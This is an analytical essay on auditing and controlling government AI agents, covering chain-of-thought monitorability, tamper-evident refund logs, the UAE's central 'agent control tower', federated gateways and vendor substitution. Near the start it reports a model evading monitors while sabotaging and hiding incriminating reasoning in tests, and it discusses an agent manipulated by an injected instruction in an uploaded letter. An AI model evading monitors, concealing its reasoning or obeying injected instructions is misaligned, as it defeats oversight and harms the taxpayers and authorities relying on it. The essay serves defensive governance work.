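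*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes whether a model's written reasoning reflects the computation that produced its answer from whether a monitor can use that reasoning to detect a particular behaviour. In one experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers a hint had changed, although seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. In the other, researchers found signs of the relevant computation inside the models, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common result. Written reasoning can therefore help detect problems even if it does not reliably explain how the model reached its answer.

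The chain of thought may also become less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it evaded OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage. Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the company also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, a company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness, and OpenAI concludes that auditing needs methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts fear future designs will make models' reasoning completely opaque. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, wants an industry standard for keeping that reasoning readable.

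Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the agent's reasoning out of their records. They argue that its form varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that vendors may prohibit customers from logging it. This seems too strict for serious cases, because reasoning can lead an auditor to better evidence. If the refund agent had written that an uploaded letter told it to pay at once, the auditor could find the letter and read the instruction there. Innocent-looking reasoning deserves much less weight, since a manipulated agent could produce it too.

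The auditor can be more certain about why the gateway allowed the payment than about the agent's reasons. The policy engine always returns the same result for the same facts, so an auditor who has version 41 of the rules and the stored evidence can run the check again. Racioppi's design also logs the result of each condition. For the taxpayer's claim, the basis for the gateway's decision probably matters more than the agent's reasons, because the authority chose the rules.

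### Who may read the log?

A log of a million tax refunds lists each recipient, amount and account, so it is nearly as sensitive as the tax files. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that showing such a log to auditors may violate the rules that the audit is meant to check. Existing privacy rules also do not specify the minimum information needed to hold an autonomous system accountable.

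Deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks the log's proofs, so personal details are hard to remove later. Oswal (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, suggests keeping them out of the permanent log, which would store only a hash of the complete request and the facts a rule needs. For a refund, the log could show that the account number had changed within 30 days without including the number. An auditor who later obtains the full request can hash it and compare the result with the stored hash. Removing details this way is easy to get wrong, and Oswal describes an early version that kept the identifier it was supposed to remove.

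A plain hash may not hide an account number, because anyone can hash millions of possible numbers until one matches. The authority should add a long random value to the details before hashing them, and store that value with the details.

The full details can go into separate encrypted storage. When the retention period ends, the authority destroys the encrypted data or the keys, and the hashes in the log still verify. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a version in which the log also records the erasure. It is less certain that this approach satisfies the EU's data protection law. Bindschaedler and colleagues say this depends on the jurisdiction and on whether someone can link the remaining data to a person.

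With this arrangement, the auditor can check the refund without seeing the whole file:

1. The auditor asks for entry 612,044.
2. The authority supplies the encrypted details, the key for that entry alone, and the 20 hashes.
3. The auditor decrypts the details, confirms that they match the hash in the entry, and computes the root.
4. The auditor gets the signed root from a witness and compares the two.

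The auditor has now seen one taxpayer's data and none of the other 999,999 entries. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' version, software derives each entry's key from a batch key, so a court that orders the authority to hand over the batch key exposes every refund in the batch. An auditor who wants a random sample should draw the entry numbers after the witnesses have signed the root. Otherwise, the authority could select the entries that make it look good.

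An auditor can sometimes check a log without seeing any of its entries. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. In an example from *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026), one agent proves to another that a client's order is below a limit without disclosing the amount. The tax authority could prove in the same way that a refund was under 2,000 euros, though the proof would be only as accurate as the amount in the log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that such proofs are harder to construct when authority has passed through several agents. Another approach, in *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), puts an AI auditor inside protected hardware, where it examines the private data, answers a limited number of questions and issues a certificate with each answer. This reveals less to the person asking,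 who must trust another model's judgement.

The witnesses need only the roots, and the auditor needs only selected entries. The taxpayer should be able to read the entry about their own refund without going to court. The authority could send them the entry and its proof whenever an agent pays a refund. This would partly make up for the public being unable to search the log, because each taxpayer could check the one entry they are in a position to judge. The notice would have to go to a phone number or address that the thief could not change through the portal. A taxpayer who received it on 7 October might have noticed the unfamiliar account that afternoon, while the bank still had some chance of recalling the money.

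## Can a government run all its agents through one control point?

The refund log covers one tax authority's agents, but a government with fifty agencies has to decide whether each agency runs its own gateway and log or all agents connect to a central system. The United Arab Emirates has chosen a central system. In October 2026, Omar Al Olama, its minister of state for AI, said every agent the federal government deploys must connect to an "agent control tower".

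### From a target to a tower

In April 2026, six months before the government described the tower, Prime Minister Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid said that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will judge ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the change. None of the criteria he listed concerns errors, so a minister has a clearer reason to deploy an agent than to hold one back.

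On 18 May the Cabinet approved a framework for the project that requires each ministry to form a team under its minister, set targets and measure results (Dubai Media Office, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*). The announcement contains no rules on what agents may do or what they must log.

Two days later the government launched its first four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, describes the first three mainly as helping staff. The customer service agent, for instance, finds information for the employee who answers the customer. The technical support agent manages IT services, so it may have more freedom to make changes, but none of the four resembles an agent that pays refunds on its own.

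Al Olama described the tower on 14 October at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reports that he suggested nobody had mentioned it publicly before. On 25 November, the Cabinet approved a strategy for AI agents and a shared technical platform, FedAI.

The evidence for these elements varies a good deal:

| Element | What supports it |
|---|---|
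| Target of 50% within two years | Cabinet announcements |
| FedAI and its National AI Gateway | Cabinet approval and a list of 17 partners |
| Division of services into 70% and 30% | Al Olama's remarks, without a list of services |
| A tower to which every federal agent connects | Al Olama's remarks |
| Continuous audit by agents and people | Al Olama's remarks, without the auditors' names |
| Power to block an action | No clear statement |

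As of late November 2026, there appears to be no public technical description of the tower, no independent audit and no published incident involving an agent connected to it. The lack of published incidents is weak evidence of safety, because no known rule requires the government to publish them. Aben Pagar, a risk consultant quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*, says many governance frameworks in the Gulf are clear as strategy but less mature in daily operation. His comment is about the region in general, but it is a good reason to want evidence beyond a minister's description.

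### Which services may use agents?

Al Olama said that officials had mapped all government services before settling on the target. About 70% could tolerate some use of AI. The government is not considering agents for the other 30%, where the risk from a mistake was too high. If the target counts services in the same way, the government will have to use agents in about five of every seven services that can tolerate them.

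He also drew a "red line" at decisions that affect a person's livelihood, and gave passport renewal as an example of a low-risk service. It is hard to tell which decisions cross this line, because a foreign worker whose passport comes late may lose a job, and a tax audit can ruin a small shop.

Sorting whole services is also cruder than He and Yu's proposal to score each action. Renewing a passport may be routine, but an agent that handles renewals might also be able to change the delivery address. The mapping is still useful as a first filter because it keeps agents out of some services altogether, and that protection does not depend on any software working correctly.

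### What the tower records

Gulf News' *Every federal AI agent will be monitored* quotes Al Olama as saying that the tower logs "every action and every specific thought" of an agent. These "thoughts" are presumably the model's written reasoning, which may not show how it reached a decision. WAM (2026), the state news agency, quotes him describing two audits, one by agents and one by humans. The agents could examine every entry, while people could probably read only a sample.

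Whether the tower can also stop an action depends on what "connect" means. For a payment like the 1,840-euro refund, there are three possibilities:

| What connecting could mean | What happens to the 1,840 euros |
|---|---|
| The agent sends the tower a copy of its log | The tower records a payment that has already gone out |
| The tower receives each step live and its operators can disconnect the agent | This payment probably goes out, but the operators may prevent the next one |
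| Each action needs the tower's approval or a credential that only the tower holds | The tower can refuse the payment, if somebody has written a rule about new accounts |

Most of what Al Olama said fits the first possibility. Sky News Arabia's *كيف تراقب الإمارات الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (How does the UAE monitor artificial intelligence?) goes a little further, summarising the oversight as meant to detect faults or unexpected behaviour and deal with them immediately. That could be the second possibility, but the article doesn't explain how this would work.

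The best hint of the third is a comparison with banks, where one employee prepares a transaction and another has to approve it. Gulf News attributes this comparison to Al Olama but calls the system of permissions "proposed". WAM attributes the remarks about permission levels and the ability to reverse an agent's actions to Gabon's digital minister, Mark-Alexandre Doumba. The two reports also differ on which minister said that the institution deploying an agent is responsible for harm to a citizen. Neither remark can safely be treated as settled Emirati policy.

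For now, the tower is best understood as a recording and auditing system that may have some power to intervene. Two tests could settle whether it can block orders and whether agents can bypass it. An auditor could have a connected agent send a harmless but forbidden order and see whether it reaches the payment system. The auditor could then disconnect the agent and have it send a permitted order. If that order goes through, the duty to connect is only an instruction to ministries, and an unconnected agent can act without appearing in the log.

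### A gateway to models

It is also unclear from FedAI and the National AI Gateway whether a government can run all its agents through one control point. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) describes FedAI as a platform on which federal bodies develop and run agents, with the Gateway as its "single secure point of access". Emarat Al Youm's *بحضور حمدان بن محمد.. حكومة الإمارات تعلن الدفعة الأولى من شركاء* (an Arabic report on the first FedAI partners) describes the Gateway as the place where agencies find approved suppliers, available products, examples of use and technical requirements. The 17 partners include the Emirati company G42 as well as Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS, so a separate question is what happens if a foreign supplier withdraws.

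This Gateway therefore seems to control which AI products government agencies can get. Unlike the tax authority's payment gateway, it would not stop an AI agent from paying a thief.

The Gateway may still help, because if agencies get their agents through one platform, it could connect each agent to the tower before the agent starts. Emarat Al Youm also presents the platform as an alternative to the unregulated use of online tools, and agents used that way would be the hardest to find. In its strategy, the Cabinet aims to run at least 90% of agent systems inside secure government infrastructure. Up to a tenth could therefore run elsewhere, and officials have not explained how those would connect to the tower.

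The Cabinet also approved a National Zero Trust Security Policy. Zero trust means a system should check every request, even from inside its own network. The policy could require a check at the point of action, which the descriptions of the tower don't mention, but the announcement gives only the policy's name.

### Abu Dhabi's separate programme

Even the Emirates has more than one centre of control, since Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, has its own government and its own programme. Khaleej Times' *AI agents could be tricked into accessing sensitive UAE government data* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement is putting more than 50 entities under new protections, including monitoring, auditing, guardrails and the ability to shut down a model that misbehaves. Najyb Al Maskari, who runs the department's cyber security operations, worries mainly about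 an attacker getting an agent to transfer money as if somebody had authorised it.

His description is more explicit about shutdown than anything officials have said about the federal tower. But shutting down a model stops every agent that uses it, including those doing useful work. The department is still building these protections and has published no results. There is also no public sign that Abu Dhabi's agents report to the federal tower.

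### Separate gateways with signed records

The alternative to a single control point is a federated design. Each agency runs its own gateway, holds its own credentials and signs its own records, while a small central body decides which agencies and keys the others should trust.

Estonia's X-Road, which government agencies have used to exchange data since 2001, is a working precedent for the signed exchange. Suppose that the tax authority wants to know whether a taxpayer has died before it pays a refund:

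1. The authority's software sends the question to the authority's own X-Road server.
2. That server signs the question with the authority's key, encrypts it and sends it straight to the population register's server.
3. The register's server verifies the signature and checks whether the register has given the tax authority access to this service.
4. The register returns a signed answer, and each side keeps a signed and timestamped record of the exchange.

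A central operator publishes the list of members and of the certificate and timestamping services they should trust. The question and the answer do not pass through the operator. If the central server fails, the agencies can continue for a limited time with their last copy of the list.

The two records help an auditor because the tax authority could not easily deny receiving an answer that the register had signed, and neither side could change its own copy without creating a mismatch.

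However, X-Road does much less than a gateway for agents would. It identifies the organisation that sent a request, so the signature would not show the register whether a clerk or an agent had made it. It checks whether the authority may use a service, but not whether a particular refund is sensible. A payment that stays within the tax authority's own systems would not pass through X-Road, so there would be no second record. A federated system for agents would have to add agent identities, mandates and rules for each action.

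### Weighing the two designs

A central tower makes it easier to apply the same rule everywhere. If thieves start changing account numbers in several agencies' files, the government can write the 30-day rule once. But a mistake, such as a limit in cents that the software reads as euros, also applies everywhere. Agencies also need different rules, because a delay that is harmless for a tax refund could be serious for a housing benefit. A federated system can handle this by letting each agency add its own rules to a signed minimum set published by the centre. The gateways would refuse to act under an outdated version.

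A central control point can stop an agent fastest, provided that it controls the agent's credentials. Its advantage over a well-built federation is small, because revocations in He and Yu's tests took effect within about five seconds. A federation without a shared revocation list would be far slower, because someone would have to contact fifty agencies.

A tower that must approve every action is also a single point of failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tower works 99.9% of the time, and that fifty separate gateways, run by less specialised staff, each work 99.5% of the time:

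| | One tower | Fifty gateways |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime per agency in a year | 8.8 hours | 43.8 hours |
| Share of the time when at least one agency is down | 0.1% | 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22% |
| Effect of one failure | All fifty agencies stop | One agency stops |

The tower has less total downtime, and a small agency might reasonably prefer it. But an outage that stops refunds, passports and benefits together is much worse than the same number of hours spread over a year and fifty offices. The calculation also assumes that the gateways fail independently. If all fifty run the same software, one faulty update could stop them all at once.

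Similarly, an attacker who takes over a tower that holds every credential can act for the whole government, while one who takes over the tax authority's gateway can do only what the tax authority's agents can do. A tower that only keeps a log avoids this danger, but the log is still an attractive target.

Even if nobody breaks in, whoever operates a complete central log can see people's lives in detail. The Emirates plan to offer Mira, an AI assistant that lets people use government services in their own words, from March 2027. The Cabinet has told all federal bodies to connect their services to it. If the rule about the tower covers Mira, one log could show that the same person renewed a passport, asked about housing support and disputed a tax bill. In a federation, each agency would keep the part it needs and send the centre only hashes.

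Hashes would not reveal a harmful combination of steps by two agencies' agents, such as one changing an account number and the other then paying into that account. A central log could show both steps, but if the records were split across fifty logs, someone would have to compare them. The agencies could instead share a narrow signal, such as a notice that an account number has changed, with a code in place of the taxpayer's name.

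The auditor's independence matters more than the number of logs, and the Emirati arrangement looks weak on independence. WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026) names Al Olama as the leader of the project's technology and data work, which later launched FedAI. He also chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which sets standards for AI in government and ensures that federal bodies comply, according to The National's *UAE unveils AI and data authority to create 'faster and smarter' government* (2026). Officials have not said that this authority runs or audits the tower, but if it does, the same minister would be responsible for building the system, spreading its use and finding its faults. The project's goals also include moving internal audit to agents.

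The law doesn't obviously fill this gap. The country has no comprehensive AI statute, as Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* explains, so the duty to connect probably rests on government instructions. McMullen, in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, calls the tower "a serious step" but wants signed records that an auditor can verify independently of the agent and its supplier. Her request is reasonable, though she runs an identity company and has a commercial interest in it. The auditor should also be independent of the tower's operator.

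Giving each agency its own control point does not guarantee independence either. An agency that signs its own log can sign a false one, and fifty agencies may be harder to inspect than one central control point. Both designs need a witness outside the executive who can check the log and is free to publish the findings.

Most governments would probably do best to centralise the register of agents, the minimum rules and revocation, and to leave credentials, enforcement and full logs with the agencies. The Emirates may already be doing some of this, since "plug into" could mean each ministry's own gateway reports to the tower. A stronger centre is easier to justify in a small state with 80,000 federal employees than in a large federation, and Al Olama said the Emirati model would not map directly onto the United States, China or India.

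## Do the controls survive a change of model or vendor?

Several partners in the Emirati FedAI platform are American companies, so a government's agents may depend on suppliers that answer to another government. That kind of supply can stop quickly, as customers of the American developer Anthropic learned in June 2026.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that on 12 June the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including those working legally in the United States, could use its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners for the more specialised model. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, with tighter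 guardrails.

The trigger was reportedly a way around the models' guardrails that exposed their ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Legal commentators called it the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model, rather than against chips or model files. Customers got no warning and usually had no contractual remedy. Customers who had bought access through a large cloud platform lost it at the same time, because the duty fell on Anthropic, not the platform. Buying one model through two clouds therefore gives no protection against this kind of withdrawal.

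If the tax authority's refund agent had run on one of these models, it would have stopped partway through the queue. This would not have helped anyone steal, but the authority would have needed another model quickly. Whether it could have switched safely depends on its vendor independence, which is the ability to keep its rules, identities, enforcement and records working when it replaces or loses a supplier.

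### Six layers of dependence

The authority depends on suppliers for more than the model. For each layer, the table gives an example of what could go wrong:

| Layer | The supplier changes its terms | It updates silently | It withdraws | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It forbids use in tax decisions | The agent proposes different payments | The agent stops | Another vendor's model, or an open-weight model on the authority's servers |
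| Agent software | The licence fee triples | Tool calls arrive in a format the gateway rejects | Nobody repairs security flaws | Open-source software with an adapter to the gateway |
| Identity service | It charges for every agent | Credentials last a day instead of ten minutes | Agents cannot renew their credentials | A second issuer that follows the same standards |
| Policy engine | Newer versions cost extra | An old rule gives a new answer | The gateway refuses every payment | An engine that the authority runs itself |
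| Signing keys | It limits who may use or move the keys | It weakens the protection of the keys | Nobody can sign mandates or certificates | Keys in the authority's own hardware, with a backup |
| Cloud and hardware | Storage becomes too expensive | A changed setting opens a route around the gateway | The gateway and the log go offline | A second data centre and outside copies of the log |

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

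Losing the model is the most visible failure, but it does little to weaken control, because an agent that proposes nothing cannot make a bad payment. It is more dangerous for a vendor to hold the signing keys, because it could sign a mandate in the name of the head of refunds and every check would accept it. The authority should therefore hold these keys itself, even if it rents everything else.

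Replacing a policy engine can change decisions even when the text of the rules stays the same. Cedar, for example, resolves a conflict between a permission and a prohibition differently from Racioppi's design. The authority would need to run old cases through the new engine before trusting it.

*Sovereign-by-Design A Reference Architecture for AI and Blockchain Enabled Systems* (Esposito, Marchesi and colleagues, 2026) sets similar requirements for each layer, including no lock-in to a foreign identity provider, local key management, and applications that the owner can replace. It also treats a blockchain as essential for accountability at scale. That claim seems too strong for a tax authority whose log already has independent witnesses.

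Vendors can also influence a customer without withdrawing anything. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes five ways this can happen to an army. All five could also affect a tax office, and none requires bad intentions. A vendor can build its own restrictions into the model, change the model's behaviour through an update, or use the threat of withdrawal in negotiations. It may be the only party able to see why the model refused a request. Over the years, staff may also come to treat a familiar model's limits as their own institution's rules.

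### Swapping the planning model

In a case study for their Sovereign Assurance Boundary, He and Yu describe how local control could work with foreign models. A cloud operator uses both external and domestic models to plan its work, and an external model proposes to restart some services and export diagnostic data. The proposal then takes the same route as the refund, from execution contract to gateway, but every component is local. The evidence includes tags that show which data must stay in the country, and the policy engine rejects any contract that would break the residency rules. The gateway carries out the approved contracts under a domestic identity.

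The external model never receives a credential. He and Yu say this requires the institution itself to control the evaluation of its rules, the stored evidence, the signing keys, the revocation state, the gateway's identity and the authority to execute. The model is not on this list, so in principle the operator can replace it without changing the rest.

The scenario is plausible, but He and Yu did not measure a model swap in it. The scenario also covers only data that leaves through an action. An external model has to read something about the system before it can propose an export, and whatever it reads has already been sent outside. He and Yu keep sensitive context local, which is harder for refunds because the agent needs the taxpayer's file.

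The tax authority could test the idea by replacing its model in a copy of the system and changing nothing else:

| Control | What the authority does | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Starts the agent with the new model | The identity service issues no credential until somebody registers the new version |
| Mandate | Presents the old mandate | The gateway refuses it, because it names the old model version |
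| Rules | Submits 1,000 recorded proposals with their original evidence | The gateway repeats all 1,000 decisions |
| Enforcement | Has the agent order a forbidden payment, once through the tool and once through a browser | Neither order reaches the payment system |
| Log | Asks an auditor to check one entry from before the swap and one from after | Both proofs succeed, and the entries name different models |

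The mandate is working properly in the second row, though the result may look like a failure. The head of refunds approved a particular version, so somebody should decide whether to trust another one.

The authority should then block all connections to the old vendor and run the test again. This can reveal dependencies that nobody wrote down. For example, the software that summarises evidence for the clerks may use the old vendor's model.

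Quadri designed KYA to allow for a change of agent framework. Its core contains no code from any framework, and separate adapters connect it to more than 15 of them, including LangChain and the agent toolkits from OpenAI and Anthropic. A deployer that changes frameworks should therefore need a different adapter but not new rules. Quadri also reports that KYA passed all 36 compatibility checks across the four kinds of database in which it can store records. These were the developer's own tests, and they covered storage rather than a change of model.

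KYA also hashes the agent's definition, which includes its prompt, its tools and the choice of model. If an employee replaces the model after the agent is approved, the hash no longer matches and the system flags the change. It would probably not detect a vendor putting a different model behind the same name, since the deployer's configuration would stay the same.

KYA itself depends partly on a vendor, because Quadri assumes that the company behind the toolkit holds the key for signing recommended policy updates. The design limits the damage from a stolen key, since an update can only make the rules stricter and, by default, an operator has to approve it. An attacker who stole the key and persuaded the operator to approve an update could use it to block legitimate work, but not to permit a forbidden payment.

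A replacement also has to be available when the authority needs it. Wei and Shu would ask whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws or fails certification. They point out that a system that stops in all these cases may be safe but is still brittle. As a last resort, clerks could process the refunds by hand, but a few years after automation the authority may no longer employ enough of them.

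### What does change with the model

A system can pass this test and still lose more money after the swap. If the agent proposes *N* refunds a day, a share *b* of them are bad, and the checks miss a share *m* of the bad ones, then

```
bad payments per day = N × b × m
```

If *N* is 6,000, *b* is 0.5% and *m* is 10%, three bad payments go out each day. If the new model makes bad proposals four times as often, twelve go out, even though the gateway works as before. The checks may also miss a larger share, because whoever wrote the rules had the old model's mistakes in mind.

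Models also differ in what they do when instructions are unclear. Anthropic trains Claude to pause when a task is ambiguous. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, warns in its release notes that K3 may instead make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. It advises users to set explicit constraints. Woodward and Rogoyski cite this warning as an example of capability advancing faster than reliability. An authority that switched from Claude to K3 in an emergency would rely more on its gateway when its staff knew least about the model.

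Resistance to manipulation has to be measured again too. Even if a model ignored an injected instruction in last year's tests, its replacement may follow one. People can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model by training it further.

Some thresholds work only for the model they were set for. Suppose the authority sends a refund to a clerk whenever the model's confidence score is below 90%. If a new model gives nearly everything a score of 95%, clerks will see almost no refunds, and a manager may mistake this for an improvement. The 30-day rule doesn't have this problem because it uses a date from the register.

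An automated reviewer can make the same mistakes as the model it reviews. He and Yu warn that validators become less reliable after a change of model, prompt or workload. They require validators to differ in model architecture and prompt, but concede that models may share biases from their training. Suppose an agent proposes 6,000 refunds, 60 of them are bad, and the reviewer independently misses 10% of the bad ones. Then 6 bad refunds would get past the reviewer. If the authority changed the agent to the same model as the reviewer, and the reviewer then missed every mistake the agent made, all 60 would get through.

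Validators that use the same model can also become unavailable together. He and Yu's prototype requires votes from two of three validators for its more demanding checks. If the vendor withdraws a model that two of them use, the third cannot provide a majority, and every action that needs those votes has to wait.

Before letting a new model trigger payments, the authority can review its proposals for a while without carrying them out. If the model makes no bad proposals in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, which is half a busy day's refunds, the authority can be about 95% confident that the true rate of bad proposals is below 0.1%. A model with that rate would make none in 3,000 cases only about 5% of the time. But the result applies only to ordinary claims like those in the sample, and a thief will look for unusual ones.

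### Checking which model is answering

A deployer usually relies on the vendor's word for which model it is using, because nothing in the text of a reply proves where it came from. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that a provider can save money by serving a cheaper model, an older version or a heavily compressed one. It cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights.

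Resellers can supply a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. One offered OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini but behaved like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The two models score similarly on a set of science questions (44.6% and 42.9%), but on a mathematics competition GPT-4o-mini scores 14.4% and Qwen2.5-7B only 3.3%. A customer who tested the service only on the science questions could easily have missed the substitution.

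Fingerprinting works better than a general test of ability. *One Token Is Enough* uses everyday questions with one-word answers. In an invented example, an auditor asks a service 200 times to name a fruit. The genuine model would answer "apple" about 140 times and "mango" about 40 times. If the service answers "apple" 90 times and "pear" 70 times, it is probably running a different model. The questions look harmless, so a dishonest provider would find it hard to recognise them and send only those to the real model.

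Detecting occasional substitution is harder, because no single reply will reveal that a provider sends one request in ten to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit that uses 200 requests, which cost less than 16 US cents in total, and a few minutes of the auditor's own computing. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time.

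At those rates, a tax authority that ran this audit weekly would get up to about four false alarms a year. If the audits were independent, a provider that kept substituting another model on 10% of requests would escape two in a row about 10% of the time, given the 69% detection rate. That is good value for about eight dollars a year in charges. However, the tests used the open-weight models Qwen and Gemma. The method also scores replies on the auditor's own computer, which probably requires a copy of the advertised model, and customers of Anthropic or OpenAI don't have one.

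Correctly identifying a model may not be enough to predict how it will behave. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that one tool distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using only eight questions. But it also finds that the way a provider runs a model changes continually, even when the provider has not replaced the model and believes it is serving the same one. Tools designed to tell two models apart typically don't detect these changes. The paper also cites earlier work that found software-only tests unreliable for detecting subtle substitutions.

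The authority can be certain which model it is using only if it runs the model itself. It can then hash the file of weights, keep the hash with its approval, and check the weights against it whenever the model starts. With a hosted model, it can ask the vendor for a fixed version, advance notice of changes and the right to return to an earlier version. It can also run the same few hundred refund cases every night and investigate when the model's proposals change. This tests the proposals themselves, which matter most to the authority, and works whether the cause is fraud, an update or a new server setting. The log should record a hosted model's name as the vendor's statement, since the authority has not verified it.

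### Who should have the final say?

A vendor that can change or withdraw a model for safety reasons has some control over what its customers do. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) sets out two views of whether it should have that control.

On one view, authority belongs with the developer, which sees dangerous capabilities first and knows how its model fails. A hospital or tax office would be unlikely to discover on its own that a new model can help somebody make a biological weapon. Wang finds the clearest statement of this view in a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that frontier models should undergo technical testing and audits, and that release should be blocked or reversed if a model falls short. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also relies on capability thresholds, risk reports and decisions by the company's executives.

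The other view, which Wang favours for ordinary actions, is that authority belongs with the deployer. When an agent wants to send a file to an outside law firm, the developer doesn't know whether the firm is an approved recipient, whether the account is corporate or personal, or whose approval is needed. When an agent asks for temporary access rights during an emergency, the developer can advise caution but cannot know which manager may grant an exception. The deployer knows these things and has to explain the result to a regulator or customer.

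Wang compares the two views on six criteria. The developer does better on seeing the risks of frontier models, and the deployer does better on the other five: bearing the consequences, knowing the context, working across different software, keeping evidence and avoiding concentrated power. This result depends on Wang's choice of criteria, most of which concern the daily work of an enterprise. Wang also admits being close to the development of Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, the deployer-controlled design that the paper recommends.

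The resulting proposal sensibly has developers decide whether a dangerous capability should be available at all, has deployers decide whether a particular action may go ahead, and requires both to agree when an action involves both kinds of risk. Wang accepts that some deployers will govern badly and that developers may know about hidden faults. Minimum safeguards from the developer address the first problem and better disclosure addresses the second, but neither lets the developer determine whether a particular bank's transfer is legitimate.

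A weakness in the argument is its assumption that the deployer bears the consequences. If the refund goes to a thief, the taxpayer is 1,840 euros short, at least until the authority accepts responsibility. The authority has better information than the developer, but this doesn't make it a good judge of risks that fall on other people. Its final say over actions needs to be subject to courts and outside auditors.

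The two kinds of authority are also less equal than they look. A developer can refuse to let its model process a refund the authority has approved, but it cannot make the authority pay one. If another model is ready, the refusal causes only a short delay. If the authority has built everything around one model, the refusal may stop the refund.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense faced this problem in early 2026. Anthropic had partnered with the software company Palantir in late 2024 to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies, and in July 2025 it announced a defence agreement worth up to $200 million. The department and Anthropic later disagreed about limits on the use of Anthropic's models, especially for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to reports by Reuters, the *Washington Post* and the Associated Press that Wei and Shu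 cite, the department then treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Wei and Shu's account ends in March 2026.

Wei and Shu do not take sides. They argue that the dispute revealed a structural problem, because a private company's safety limits had become limits on what a state could do. Their proposed remedy is decision sovereignty, which means that the state keeps control over six parts of any decision that AI supports. A tax authority could apply them like this:

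| Element | What the institution controls | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | The model may propose refunds but not tax penalties |
| Routing | Which model or reviewer gets a task | Claims with new account numbers go to a clerk |
| Version | When to fix, replace or restore a model | A new version waits until it has passed the tests |
| Constraint | Refusals, escalation and limits on use | The 30-day rule is in the authority's gateway |
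| Audit | Logs and the origin of data | The authority and its witnesses hold the records |
| Action | Final approval | Only the authority's gateway can pay |

With a hosted model, the authority can fully control policy, routing and action, but only partly control the other three, because the vendor can retire a version without the authority's agreement, can make the model refuse a task, and may keep the record of why it refused. Wei and Shu propose making every model replaceable and converting outputs to a common format, so that the rest of the system does not depend on one vendor's conventions. Their argument is conceptual, without experiments, and they withhold their design's internal methods as trade secrets, so outsiders can't check how well it would work.

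Making models replaceable also removes a restraint on the state. If a developer refuses to help with domestic surveillance but an agency can switch to another model the same afternoon, the refusal protects nobody. A vendor may sometimes be the only party that refuses to help a government watch people, but it is a poor substitute for a legislature or a court, since nobody elected it and its policies can change. A state that wants replaceable models therefore needs stronger legal limits on its own agencies.

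A foreign tax authority that used Claude would be exposed to decisions by both Anthropic and the US government and would have no say in them. Anthropic tried to limit the government in the Pentagon dispute, and the government limited Anthropic through the June directive.

### What independence costs a small state

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction, compliance and ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is the practical ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and carry them out within physical limits. In June 2026, a ministry with a strict data protection law, a good contract and full ownership of its files could still have had no working model.

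The physical limits on computing depend on the task. Cruzes, an engineer at a maker of network equipment, writes that racks of AI chips often give off too much heat for air cooling, and that power grids take much longer to expand than computing does. Training a large model is the most demanding task and is hard to move, but running a finished model is easier to divide between sites. A small state can therefore aim to run models without trying to train its own frontier model.

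Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for what such a state could buy:

| Capability | Indicative cost in US dollars |
|---|---|
| Domestic infrastructure for running open-weight or licensed models | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions |
| Legal control over data and the power to audit systems | Modest |
| An open-weight model adapted to a national language | Under 10 million per model |
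| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions a year |
| For comparison: one frontier model in late 2027 | 1 to 3 billion (projected) |

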